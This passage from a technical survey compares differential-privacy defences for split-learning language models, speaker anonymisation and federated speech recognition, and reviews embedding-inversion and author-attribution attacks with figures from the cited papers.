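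Chen and colleagues also trained networks to undo the mixing. The best of these scored 0.29, and only when the phone inserted no secret tokens. Based on the equations, a more direct attack seems possible. The private vector at each position is an exact weighted sum of the few messages the phone sends, and the weights are the same throughout the text. A server that knows the client's first layers could guess the opening words, compute their vectors and solve for the weights, then use those weights to recover the other vectors. The secret tokens would make the opening harder to guess. The published tests do not include this attack, and the paper warns that MixGuard does not remove all privacy risk.

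In PrivPair, Jin and colleagues put two small networks on the client. One changes the vectors before they are sent to the server, and the other converts the server's answer into something the client's last layer can use. The client trains both on public conversations. The first learns to make the server's predictions wrong while still letting the second recover a usable answer.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B sorted requests to a bank into 77 types with 62.2% accuracy with PrivPair and 64.4% without protection. The strongest attack, BiSR, recovered counselling dialogues almost completely from all four unprotected models, with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.95 or more. With PrivPair, its scores were 0.11 to 0.27. On a small device, the two networks needed 144 megabytes of memory, and the client's part of the model needed another 2,655 megabytes.

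The attack on PrivPair used a decoder trained on vectors without obfuscation. Jin and colleagues did not retrain it on obfuscated vectors because, they argue, the attacker lacks matching pairs of known texts and obfuscated vectors. However, their training procedure seems to supply such pairs. While the client trains the two networks, it runs each public text through the whole model both with and without obfuscation, and the server receives both versions because it holds the middle of the model. An attack that used these pairs would be a much better test.

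*ObfusLM* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weakened formal definition of privacy, (k, ε)-anonymity, which requires each token's embedding to be hard to tell apart from those of at least k tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The client groups similar tokens, replaces each embedding with a noisy blend of the embeddings in its group, and secretly renumbers the vocabulary. The server trains and runs the model on the new numbers, and only the client can turn the numbers in a reply back into words.

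Lin and colleagues report about 10% better performance than earlier methods and nearly 80% resistance to inversion attacks. The guarantee does not cover tokens that lack sufficiently similar neighbours, and these may include rare names. The renumbering also gives the same token the same number every time, as a substitution cipher does, so the server can count how often each number occurs and find which numbers occur together. The privacy definition covers only single embeddings, so it does not limit what these patterns reveal.

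### Defences compared on the same tasks

The designers of a defence usually choose the attacks used to test it and the settings of the defences they compare it with. Gu and colleagues built VFLAIR-LLM to compare nine defences under common conditions. Three of its attacks are designed to recover text and two to recover labels, and the server has access to the weights of every part of the model.

The benchmark combines task performance and attack success into one score. A score of 1 means the defence did not reduce accuracy and the attack failed completely. The table shows scores for BERT when the client protected both vectors and gradients during training. Every row except the last shows a defence at its best setting.

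| Defence | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Layer trained to pass on little information about the text or labels | 0.851 | 0.827 |
| Training against a simulated attacker | 0.815 | 0.794 |
| Laplace noise, ε = 50 | 0.788 | 0.750 |
| Setting small values to zero | 0.704 | 0.705 |
| Laplace noise, ε = 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 |

The two learned defences did better than noise on both tasks. However, they have no formal guarantee, and the score is an average over five attacks, so a new attack could change the ranking. Noise scored best at the smallest ε tested, 50, but even that lets the odds change by a factor of 5 × 10²¹. A sentence in the paper's appendix wrongly describes a larger ε as a stronger defence, which contradicts the paper's results.

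Gu and colleagues also varied the number of transformer blocks on the client from two to five. More blocks gave a better balance between accuracy and privacy, especially for defences that add noise. DP-Forward had shown the same benefit from adding noise later in the model, but running more blocks on the client again means more work for the phone.

### Why generating text is harder

In VFLAIR-LLM, methods that replace tokens, such as SanText and CusText, did better than vector noise on SST-2, a sentiment classification task, but worse on instructions, maths problems and programming tasks. A sentiment classifier can lose several words and still give the right answer, but the answers to the other tasks depend on details of the input, such as the numbers in a maths problem.

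Errors also build up as a model generates text, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Mai and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to using Split-and-Denoise for text generation. They also tried larger models, including LLaMA and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT. The denoiser brought the embeddings closer to the originals, but task accuracy remained unsatisfactory.

A model can generate good text because the noise is too weak to have much effect. When Chen and colleagues applied DP-Forward to Qwen3-1.7B, the model solved 46.7% of the GSM8K problems, almost the same as without protection. The gradient attack scored 0.740 with the noise and 0.743 without it.

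Jin and colleagues added noise to token embeddings at several values of ε, replaced each with a nearby token, and fine-tuned models to write counselling replies. Their formula multiplies ε by the number of dimensions, so the 0.2 they list for Ministral 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, is about 819 per unit of distance. The table uses the converted values. Both columns of scores are ROUGE-1. One measures reply quality as overlap with reference replies, and the other measures the simplest attack, in which the server reads tokens off its own copy of the last layers.

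| ε per token, per unit of distance | Reply quality | Text recovered by the simplest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | 0.318 | 0.138 |
| 819 | 0.395 | 0.490 |
| 1,229 | 0.404 | 0.650 |
| No noise | 0.404 | 0.707 |

Without any fine-tuning, the model scored 0.267. Replies were therefore close to normal quality at an ε of about 800 and clearly worse at about 400. The noise was added to the training texts, because the aim was a finished model that works on ordinary prompts. These figures therefore do not show how well a model would answer a noisy prompt. For a 500-token text, an ε of 819 per token adds up to about 410,000 per unit of distance. At that setting, the gradient attack recovered the private dialogues almost word for word, with a score of 0.994.

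## Experiments on speech

A dictated review contains the same words as a typed one, along with a voice that can identify the speaker and clues to mood, accent, age and health. Speech recognition requires only the words and emotion recognition only the mood, so researchers usually try to hide one part of a recording and keep another. An ε for speech therefore means little unless we know which part it covers.

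Researchers add noise in three main places. The first is the speaker embedding, a single vector that describes the voice in a whole recording. The second is the pitch and phonetic features, which change about 100 times a second and describe the intonation and the sounds of the words. The third is the model updates that phones send in federated training.

Most of these studies measure usefulness by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They often measure privacy by equal error rate, which shows how well an attacker can tell whether two recordings come from the same person. It is the rate at which the attacker mistakes different people for the same person when the threshold is set so that true matches are rejected at the same rate. Guessing gives 50%, so a higher rate means better privacy.

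### A noisy voice or a borrowed one

*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of disguising a voice. In both, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and an encoder computes a speaker embedding of 2,048 numbers. The system then changes the embedding, and a speech synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, reads the transcript aloud in the new voice. The synthesiser receives nothing else from the original recording, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy, the new recording keeps the embedding's guarantee for the voice.

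The first method adds multivariate Laplace noise to the embedding. The system clips every embedding to a length of at most 18.5, which makes the sensitivity 37, so the noise has an average length of 2,048 × 37/ε. At ε = 1 that is about 75,800, while a typical embedding has a length of about 16. No two embeddings in the test recordings were more than 7.18 apart. Using that figure as the sensitivity would cut the noise by a factor of five, but the guarantee would not cover a new speaker with an unusual voice.

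The second method replaces the speaker's embedding with that of a donor, chosen from 527 public speakers by the exponential mechanism, which DeepCandidate also uses for documents. Each donor's weight is e^(ε·s/4), where s is the cosine similarity between the donor's embedding and the speaker's. Since s lies between −1 and 1, changing the speaker changes any weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the method satisfies ε-local differential privacy by the same argument as DeepCandidate. The system can choose a new donor for each recording, or choose one donor per speaker and reuse it, which keeps the total privacy loss from these choices to at most ε per speaker.

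Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested both methods on recordings of 109 speakers, with two attackers. The ignorant attacker compares original recordings of a suspect with disguised ones. The informed attacker disguises his recordings of the suspect with the same method and ε before comparing them. In the harder of two tests, every recording contains the same sentence, so differences in wording can't mask similarities between voices.

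| | Laplace noise | New donor for each recording | One donor per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε up to which attacks stay at their weakest | about 2,600 | about 100 | every ε tested |
| Informed attacker's equal error rate, same sentence | about 33% at ε = 500, with five recordings | near 50% up to ε = 500, then down to 26% | near 50% |
| True matches found at 1% false matches, same sentence | 20–30% at ε ≈ 2,500 | about 1% | about 1% |
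| Word error rate | 2–6% | 4–8% | 4–8% |

Knowing the method helped the attacker against Laplace noise, lowering the equal error rate by 5 to 10 points when the sentences matched but usually by only one or two when they differed. Having five recordings of the suspect instead of one lowered it by another 6 to 8 points, because averaging several noisy copies reduces the noise.

The equal error rate also doesn't show how exposed some speakers are. By that measure, Laplace noise protects speakers almost as well near ε = 2,500 as at any ε, yet the informed attacker could still confirm 20–30% of true matches with few false ones. Donor selection prevented such confident matches even at large ε, probably because only 18 of the 527 donors are then chosen, so many speakers get the same voice and a perfect match is weak evidence of identity.

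Tsaprazlis and colleagues suspect that below ε ≈ 2,600, Laplace noise protects people mainly by breaking the synthesiser, which often fails to stop and produces generic speech. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the word error rate, which is 2–6% at every ε.

Donor selection reaches the same measured privacy at a much smaller ε, but ε = 100 is still too large for the proof to guarantee much, so the evidence for privacy is that attacks failed. Lowering ε further would do little harm, because with donor selection, word error rate, naturalness and the recognition of spoken commands barely depend on it. If the server needs only the words, the phone could pick a donor at random, with ε = 0, and the new voice would reveal nothing about the speaker's own.

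A larger ε is useful because it makes the new voice more like the old one. In a separate test with 100,000 candidates, made by blending donors' embeddings, the average cosine similarity between the old and new voices rose from 0.004 for a random choice to 0.665 at ε = 50. Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not test attacks on this larger pool. The similarity figures also conflict with their other measurements, which show that the embeddings are about 16 long and never more than 10.74 apart. Any two such embeddings must have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.75 or more. The difference could arise if they subtracted the average embedding before measuring similarity.

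Using one donor per speaker gives all of a speaker's recordings the same new voice, so the server can group them under one pseudonym. These tests don't measure that drawback. The near-perfect scores at high ε are also surprising, because at ε = 2,500 the system almost always picks one of the closest donors. An informed attacker who runs it on the same speaker should therefore often get the same voice. When the system chooses a donor for each recording, this happens often enough for the attacker to link recordings.

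The synthesiser has 1.7 billion parameters and used about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory for a batch of 16 recordings. For now, the method is better suited to an organisation that wants to share recordings than to running on an ordinary phone.

### Noise on intonation and speech sounds

Reading out a transcript discards the speaker's intonation and rhythm. In *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization*, Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues (2022) tried to keep them. They started from an existing system that replaces the speaker embedding with an artificial one but passes on the original pitch and phonetic features. They showed that these features can still identify the speaker. Among 921 speakers, a classifier picked the right one 97% of the time from the phonetic features and 38% of the time from the pitch alone.

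Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore choose the new speaker embedding independently of the recording and add noise to everything else that passes through:

1. An encoder turns the pitch curve into values between 0 and 1, the system adds Laplace noise, and a decoder rebuilds a curve. Training rewards curves that correlate with the original, which favours the overall rise and fall over small personal variations.
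2. A speech recogniser's internal layers turn each frame of 10 milliseconds into 256 phonetic features. The system rescales them to L1 norm 1 and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε, as FEDERATE does for a whole text.
3. A synthesiser combines the noisy pitch, the noisy phonetic features and the new speaker embedding.

The ε for phonetic features covers only one frame, and the average recording in the data has 743 frames, or 7.4 seconds. When the pitch curve and each frame have the same ε, the total ε for an average recording is 744 times the stated value.

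| Stated ε | Total ε for an average recording | Equal error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 74,400 | 24.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 7,440 | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 744 | 30.0% | 7.8% |

The noise roughly doubled the attacker's error rate and added 2.4 points to the word error rate. An equal error rate of 30% still means a lot of leakage, but this attacker was stronger than the ones Tsaprazlis and colleagues used because his voice-comparison model was trained on speech that had gone through the same anonymiser. Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not retrain their attackers' models and warn that a retrained attacker might do better, so the two studies' error rates are not directly comparable.

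The proof also covers fewer pairs of recordings than it appears to. The output has the same length as the original, and the system removes the frames that have no pitch, such as silences and the sound "p", then later puts them back in their original positions. Recordings with different lengths or patterns of silence therefore remain easy to tell apart at any ε. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the speaking rate may reveal a little about the speaker.

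The reported word error rate of 6% for a recogniser using the noisy phonetic features is surprisingly low for the stated noise. At ε = 1, Laplace noise of scale 2 lets through at most 0.15 bits of information per frame, whatever the encoder does. That is about 114 bits for an average recording, or six bits per word at a normal speaking rate. Six bits can distinguish at most 64 words, even with an ideal code.

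The pitch results also suggest that the code may have added less noise than the formulas prescribe, which would make the true ε larger than the stated one. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that the overall shape of the pitch curve generally survives at ε = 10 and even at ε = 1. With the noise in their formula, however, the best possible receiver could tell even two opposite curves apart only about 60% of the time at ε = 10.

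### Names and facts stay in the words

Suppose the customer says, "This is Maria Keller, and I had my second knee operation in March." After either kind of disguise, the recording still contains the name, operation and month, but in a stranger's voice. Lowering the ε for the voice doesn't change this, because the guarantee of Tsaprazlis and colleagues covers only two voices reading the same transcript.

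Vocabulary and phrasing can also identify speakers, as they can writers. Tsaprazlis and colleagues do not test attackers who read the transcript. Reusing one donor voice for a customer makes this gap worse, because one recording that contains the customer's name identifies every other recording in that voice.

The definition that Shamsabadi and colleagues use formally covers the words, because it compares any two recordings, whatever the speaker said. But a total ε of 744 or more is large enough to allow the words to remain intelligible, as the researchers intended. They describe a fundamental gap between differential privacy, which makes any two recordings hard to tell apart, and their aim of hiding only the speaker. An ε small enough to hide a spoken name would also make the rest of the sentence unintelligible.

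To protect names and medical facts, a phone must therefore also change the transcript, by removing details or using one of the methods for text. The accuracy lost on text adds to any lost by disguising the voice.

### A tokeniser trained with noise

Language models that handle speech usually receive it as a sequence of tokens. Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning*, describe a tokeniser from Amazon that tries to separate what someone says and how they say it from who is speaking. For every 40 milliseconds of speech, it produces one of 16,384 "semantic" tokens and five other tokens that hold the rest of the sound, and only the semantic token is meant to be safe to share.

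During training, the researchers clip the vector behind the semantic token and add Laplace noise with ε = 15. They also train the tokeniser to defeat a speaker-recognition classifier. In use, they switch the noise off, so the same recording always produces the same tokens. The released tokens therefore have no local differential privacy guarantee at any finite ε. Leaving the noise on would give a guarantee for each token, but the privacy loss over a six-second recording would add up to ε = 2,250.

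Training with noise still made speakers harder to recognise. In one test, an attacker took a recording reconstructed from semantic tokens and ranked 7,974 speakers by how similar their reconstructed recordings were to it. For the median speaker, the correct person's average rank was 495 after training without noise and 1,029 after training with it. Random ranking would give 3,987.5. For the most exposed 1% of speakers, the average rank was at most 35 without noise and 160 with it. When the attacker started from an original recording instead, those limits were 12 and 69.

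Tura-Vecino and colleagues interpret an average rank of 160 over 100 trials as meaning that at least 159 other speakers are indistinguishable from the right one. That is too strong, because the right speaker could still have come first in some trials. The attacker also used a standard voice-comparison model that had not been trained on tokenised speech.

Speech rebuilt from the semantic tokens had a word error rate of 9.1%, compared with 5.3% for the original recordings. Another tokeniser, SpeechTokenizer, had an error rate of 7.7% and hid speakers better, with a median rank of 1,930, even though it adds no privacy noise. But it removed much more of the emotion. The correlation between the sentiment of the original and rebuilt speech was 0.27 for SpeechTokenizer and 0.53 for Amazon's system.

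### Recognising emotion without revealing gender

Emotion recognition is harder to preserve, because the cues to mood are in the voice. In tests by Tsaprazlis and colleagues, adding Laplace noise to the speaker embedding made neutral speech easier to recognise but anger, happiness and sadness harder. With donor selection, accuracy stayed about the same at every ε. But the synthesiser receives none of the original intonation, so any remaining signs of emotion must come from the words or the donor's voice.

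Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning*, studied phones that train an emotion classifier together and send only gradients. They used recordings of 91 actors expressing four emotions. Without protection, the classifier was right about 66% of the time. An attacker who had trained an attack on gradients from 30 other speakers could infer the speaker's gender, age group or race from a client's gradients about 83–85% of the time.

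Tan and colleagues compared three defences at values of ε from 1 to 50:

| What the phone changes | Effect on emotion accuracy | Protection against the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient, with Gaussian noise | Large loss at small ε | Weaker than changing the matching trait |
| The whole speaker embedding, by swapping it for a similar one | Slight loss | Weaker than changing the matching trait |
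| An embedding of one trait, such as gender, by swapping it for a similar one | Slight loss | Best, if the user has chosen the right trait |

An embedding trained to represent age or race did little to hide gender. A user must therefore know in advance which trait an attacker will look for, and protecting several traits uses more of the privacy budget.

The swaps give metric privacy, with a stated bound of ε times the angle between two embeddings. The published proof omits the sums that make the selection probabilities add up to 1. Including them doubles the bound, so a stated ε of 10 becomes 20 per unit of angle. The guarantee also covers only the trait embedding. The phone combines the new embedding with the rest of the original speech, which may still contain clues to the same trait.

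### Speech recognition with noisy updates

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) describes attacks on federated training of speech recognisers. From clients' model updates, the attacks inferred speakers' age, accent and emotion, and whether they had a speech disorder, more often than chance. Age and accent were the most exposed. Training the model on a small, varied sample of accents before the clients joined made the attack much less effective for those accents.

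Most work on private speech recognition adds noise to the model updates. This usually gives central rather than local differential privacy, because the server may still see each update with little noise.

*Sotto Voce* (Shoemate, Jett and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for organisations that want to pool their recordings. Each organisation adds noise to its own gradients before sharing them, so speakers have to trust the organisation that recorded them but not the others. The researchers tested the system on a small classifier of speech sounds, with ε = 100 for every training step. They called the total ε prohibitively large and advised against using such values.

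In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Pelikan, Azam and colleagues at Apple trained a much larger recogniser, with about 250 million parameters. They first trained the model on 100 hours of audiobooks, then simulated federated training on English recordings from 34,753 volunteers. The privacy guarantee covers all the data from any one user.

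Noise affected the attention layers much more than some other layers, because their updates were about a tenth the size. Clipping each layer separately, with its own share of the total limit, solved much of this problem. At one noise level, it reduced the word error rate from 31.1% to 20.4%.

| Noise setting | Word error rate | ε for the 34,753 users simulated | ε with many more users |
|---|---|---|---|
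| Before federated training | 61.2% | 0 | 0 |
| No noise | 19.1% | no limit | no limit |
| Lower noise | 20.4% | 120 million | 7.2 with about 70 million users |
| Higher noise | 23.7% | 11 million | 4.5 with about 7 million users |

Pelikan and colleagues measured accuracy in simulations with almost no formal privacy. They extrapolated the useful values of ε by assuming that training would work equally well with 204,800 users in each round instead of 1,024. This is plausible because more users would allow more total noise for the same error in the average, but they could not test it at that scale.

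Even with 70 million users, the result would not protect anyone from a server that saw individual updates, because each phone would add noise with a standard deviation of just 0.0014 times the maximum length of its update. For two users with opposite updates, the average local privacy loss in a single round would be about a million. Pelikan and colleagues note that secure aggregation can strengthen protection, and a system like this would need it if users did not trust the server.

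Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, say they rely on a trusted server to add the noise. They trained systems that join a speech encoder to a language model on audiobooks read by 316 speakers in eight European languages. Clipping each layer separately worked badly when the layers shared a single limit, because most of that limit went to the encoder's many parameters. In the worst case, the word error rate rose to 99%.

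Giving the encoder and the language model separate limits avoided this. For Whisper combined with TinyLlama, the word error rate was 18.4% without noise, 19.6% with one limit for the whole update and 19.9% with separate limits. For Voxtral, whose two parts are better balanced, the word error rate was 14.1% with the best private method and 13.6% without noise.

One private model appeared to do better than training without noise, with an error rate of 14.6% against 17.6%. Luque and colleagues traced this to a poor learning rate. With a better one, the error rate was 12.6% for training without noise and 14.4% for the best private method.

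Luque and colleagues do not report ε, but their settings imply a very large value. The noise in each round is a tenth of the clipping limit, and an average client takes part in 12 of the 40 rounds. This gives an average privacy loss of roughly 600, even against someone who sees only the successive models the server releases. Separate limits reduce the encoder's part of this loss to about 30. Luque and colleagues present this as protection for speakers' voices but did not test it with an attack.

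### Speech results side by side

The table lists protection from the server separately from protection from people who see only the trained model. Word error rates are comparable only within a row, because the studies use different recordings and recognisers.

| Study and task | What receives the noise | What is protected, and from whom | ε | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsaprazlis and colleagues, sharing speech | Speaker embedding | The voice, from the server | About 2,600 per recording | Word error rate 2–6%; emotion harder to recognise |
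| Tsaprazlis and colleagues, sharing speech | Choice of donor voice | The voice, from the server | 100 per recording or per speaker | Word error rate 4–8% |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues, sharing speech | Pitch and phonetic features | Differences between recordings with the same length and pauses, from the server | 744 per average recording | Word error rate up from 5.4% to 7.8% |
| Tura-Vecino and colleagues, speech tokens | Vector behind the semantic token, in training only | No formal guarantee for the tokens | 15 per token, in training only | Word error rate up from 5.3% to 9.1% for the whole tokeniser |
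| Tan and colleagues, emotion recognition | Embedding of gender, age or race | The chosen trait, from the server | 1–50 × angle as stated; twice that when corrected | Slight loss from 66% accuracy |
| Pelikan and colleagues, speech recognition | Model updates | All of a user's data, from people who see the model | 7.2, extrapolated to 70 million users | Word error rate up from 19.1% to 20.4% |
| Luque and colleagues, speech recognition with Voxtral | Sum of model updates | All of a speaker's data, from people who see the model | Not stated; probably above 600 | Word error rate up from 13.6% to 14.1% |

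## What attackers recover from noisy embeddings

Most systems that keep text or speech useful use an ε so large that the proven privacy guarantee is weak. Whether they protect anyone then depends on what an attacker can recover in practice, which researchers measure by running attacks.

### How an attack experiment works

Suppose the seller's server receives the noisy vector for the knee-brace review. The server usually has the encoder, because the seller supplied it. It can collect any number of public reviews, encode them, add the same noise as the phone, and train a model to turn noisy vectors back into text. Researchers call an attacker who trains on noisy data in this way adaptive, and one who trains only on clean data static. Privacy proofs assume that everyone knows the noise method, so a test with only a static attacker is too easy to pass.

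The result also depends on how the attack is scored. An attacker who reconstructs the review as "Helped after my second operation, but the belt broke in a month" has not recovered it exactly, but he has ten of the twelve words and knows about the operation. Any score also needs to be compared with guessing, because an attacker who always names the most prolific of ten reviewers will sometimes be right without using the embeddings.

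An attack shows only the minimum that noisy embeddings leak. If it fails, a different attack might still succeed. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* compares three attacks on the same embeddings, protected by multivariate Laplace noise under metric privacy. The table shows the share of sensitive words, mostly names, that each attack recovered.

| Attack | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
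|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, which rebuilds the text in many rounds | 60.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| GEIA, which generates the text in one pass | 25.3% | 20.6% | 12.3% |
| MLC, a small network that predicts which words occur | 53.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% |

Vec2Text was the best attack without noise and the worst at ε = 5. Testing with Vec2Text alone would have put the leakage at 7%, when it was at least 19%. The attack tests on DPNR were also falsely reassuring, because its noise was 768 times too small.

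### Recovering text when there is no noise

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* introduced Vec2Text, an attack that reconstructs text from its embedding. One model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker then encodes the guess, and a second model corrects it using the difference between the two embeddings. On 32-token Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR, an open encoder, the first guess alone recovered none word for word, while 50 rounds of correction, with several candidates kept in each, recovered 92%.

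Longer texts were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, the attack exactly recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. An inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. When clinical notes were cut to 32 tokens, the attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names in them.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the GTR test and recovered 94% of the passages. They found that an attack model built for passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5% of 32-token passages, so an attacker needs a model suited to the length of the text. The same model recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, although it was not trained on passwords.

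Elaasar and Lopes adapted Vec2Text to newer encoders. They recovered nearly half of the health-related instructions and 24.5% of the general instructions from an OpenAI encoder's embeddings. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, and they warn that the figures apply to one version of one attack.

Language models that produce one vector per token are easier to invert. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that these models turn different texts into different sequences of internal vectors. They also found no two texts with the same vectors in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm, SipIt, rebuilds the exact text from left to right. The vector at each position depends only on that token and the earlier ones, so the attacker can try tokens until one reproduces the vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden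 States* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model's last layer. Those vectors also fit only one text, and the remaining difficulty is finding it efficiently.

An encoder provides no differential privacy by itself, however thoroughly it seems to scramble the text, because no finite ε is possible when only one text can produce a given output. Adding Laplace or Gaussian noise means that every text could have produced any vector, so the attacker can only estimate which texts are more likely.

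### Attackers who prepare for the noise

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* tests adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate as a defence. The noise cut the attack's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences in the recovered text match the original, to 13% of its original value, while search accuracy fell by only 2%. Seputis and colleagues found the same trend. They also tried rounding each coordinate to 8 bits, which cut BLEU from 59 to 19 out of 100 on one dataset without harming search. But ordinary rounding isn't random, so it gives no differential privacy.

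These tests used attack models trained on clean vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) prepared its attack for noise of the same strength. The table gives its results for GTR, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. Token F1 measures the overlap in single tokens, regardless of order.

| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean vectors | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 |
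| Trained to remove noise first | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Same method with no noise to overcome | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Training on noisy vectors helped only a little because Vec2Text compares embeddings. In this experiment, the attacker could encode guesses only through a service that added noise to them too, so both embeddings in each comparison were noisy. Wang and colleagues put both through a denoising network before comparing them. The network was trained without clean vectors. Such training is possible when the strength of Gaussian noise is known, because Stein's unbiased risk estimate can then estimate a denoiser's expected error from the noisy vectors alone.

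The attack also worked on unfamiliar kinds of text. On medical exam questions, it again scored 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the attack trained on noisy vectors without a denoiser. The attack would be even easier for a server that holds the encoder, because the server can compute clean vectors for any number of public texts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise alone does not prevent leakage, but they tested only very weak noise. For vectors of length 1, a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 21,000 at δ = 0.00001. At ε = 10 the noise would be 100 times as strong, and their experiments do not show how much a denoiser could recover from embeddings that noisy.

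*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* reports results at much smaller stated privacy budgets. It measures usefulness by how well the similarity of two embeddings predicts the similarity of their sentences.

| ε per unit of distance | Sensitive words recovered by Vec2Text | Usefulness (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 38% | 0.72 |
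| 40 | 48% | 0.74 |
| No noise | 60% | 0.74 |

The stated noise is too large to explain the results at ε = 10, where it seems to block most of the attack while keeping most of the embeddings' usefulness. In GTR's 768 dimensions, the formula gives noise about 77 units long at ε = 10, while the embeddings are at most about 1 unit long. The similarity of two such embeddings lies between −1 and 1, and noise on just one of them would add a random error of about 2.8. A correlation of 0.61 could not occur with errors that large. Unless the experiments rescaled the embeddings, the code probably added much less noise than the formula prescribes, so the true ε would be far above 10. The comparison between the three attacks still holds, because all three were tested with the same noise.

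### Inferring a single trait

Attribute inference needs much less information than reconstruction, because the attacker wants only one fact. In the same paper's tests on clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered the following shares of sensitive details:

| Detail | No noise | Laplace noise, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88% | 43% |
| Age | 58% | 32% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% |

The 43% score for sex shows why reconstruction is a poor test of attribute inference. An attacker who always guessed the more common sex would be right at least half the time, so the reconstructed text must often have failed to give the patient's sex. A classifier trained to guess sex from the vector might do much better. For example, a similar classifier could still get some information about a writer's race from FEDERATE's noisy vectors.

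The concept-aware paper's own defence, SPARSE, lets users name a concept they want to hide, learns which coordinates reveal it, and gives those coordinates most of the noise. This reduced the recovery of patients' sex to 28%. But coordinates that seem harmless may get almost no noise, which the privacy proof allows for by using a different measure of distance. Under ordinary distance, the worst-case ε could be about 1,000 times the stated one.

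Most tests also give the attacker only one vector per person, while a server may receive many from the same account. With Gaussian noise at ε = 1, the best possible attacker can tell two opposite embeddings apart only 55% of the time. If a trait flipped all of a user's embeddings to their opposites, combining 25 vectors would raise the attacker's success rate to 75%, and combining 100 would raise it to 91%.

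### Language models that reconstruct sanitised text

Word-level noise changes each word separately, so the words that survive give clues to the ones that don't. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested in 2025 whether language models could use these clues to restore the original text. They used four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | ε per word |
|---|---|
| SanText+, which samples replacements for the less common words | 1, 2, 3 |
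| The Laplace mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues | 1, 10, 20 |
| The version by Xu and colleagues with stretched noise | 1, 10, 20 |
| 1-Diffractor, which arranges the vocabulary in a line and moves each word a random distance along it | 0.1, 1, 2 |

These values are averages because every document in a dataset got the same total budget. These budgets ranged from 7 to about 6,100, and under metric privacy they still have to be multiplied by distances. The datasets were 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, 12,283 emails by 28 Enron employees, and 709 posts by 50 members of a mental-health forum.

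The attacker showed a language model three texts before and after sanitisation, then asked it to restore other sanitised texts. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all three datasets, and two open models on the emails and forum posts. They measured how close the restored texts were in meaning to the originals, how fluent they were, and whether a classifier could identify who wrote them.

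The language models restored some of the meaning. On a scale where 1 means the meaning is the same, Yelp reviews sanitised by SanText+ at ε = 1 scored 0.42 before GPT-4o mini reconstructed them and 0.62 afterwards. For the Laplace mechanism at ε = 10, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.53. Such gains were rarely as large as the difference in score between one ε and the next higher one tested.

GPT-4o mini fabricated content when too little of the original text survived the noise. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism turned an email about a birthday weekend into unrelated words, from which the model produced a story about sports fans and a prosciutto party. At ε = 20, three first names and a place name survived, so a reader could pick them out without a language model.

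### Who wrote it

An attacker can identify a text's author without recovering the text. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained one author classifier on original texts and another on texts processed in the same way as the target. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on texts processed with the Laplace mechanism, before and after GPT-4o mini rewrote them. Always guessing the most prolific author would be right about 17% of the time for the reviews and 8% for the emails.

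| Texts and ε per word | Static, sanitised | Adaptive, sanitised | Static, rewritten | Adaptive, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ε = 1 | 20.2% | 73.5% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Yelp, ε = 10 | 34.1% | 76.0% | 32.1% | 50.6% |
| Yelp, ε = 20 | 55.9% | 84.0% | 52.5% | 76.5% |
| Emails, ε = 1 | 7.0% | 20.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| Emails, ε = 10 | 11.9% | 28.4% | 23.1% | 25.5% |
| Emails, ε = 20 | 14.7% | 33.3% | 29.5% | 31.2% |

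On Yelp at ε = 1, the adaptive attacker identified almost three quarters of the authors, while the static attacker did little better than guessing. Testing only the static attacker would have made the noise look like a good defence. At the same setting, a sentiment classifier did no better than always predicting "positive", so the noise had destroyed the information a company would want while leaving much of what identifies the writer.

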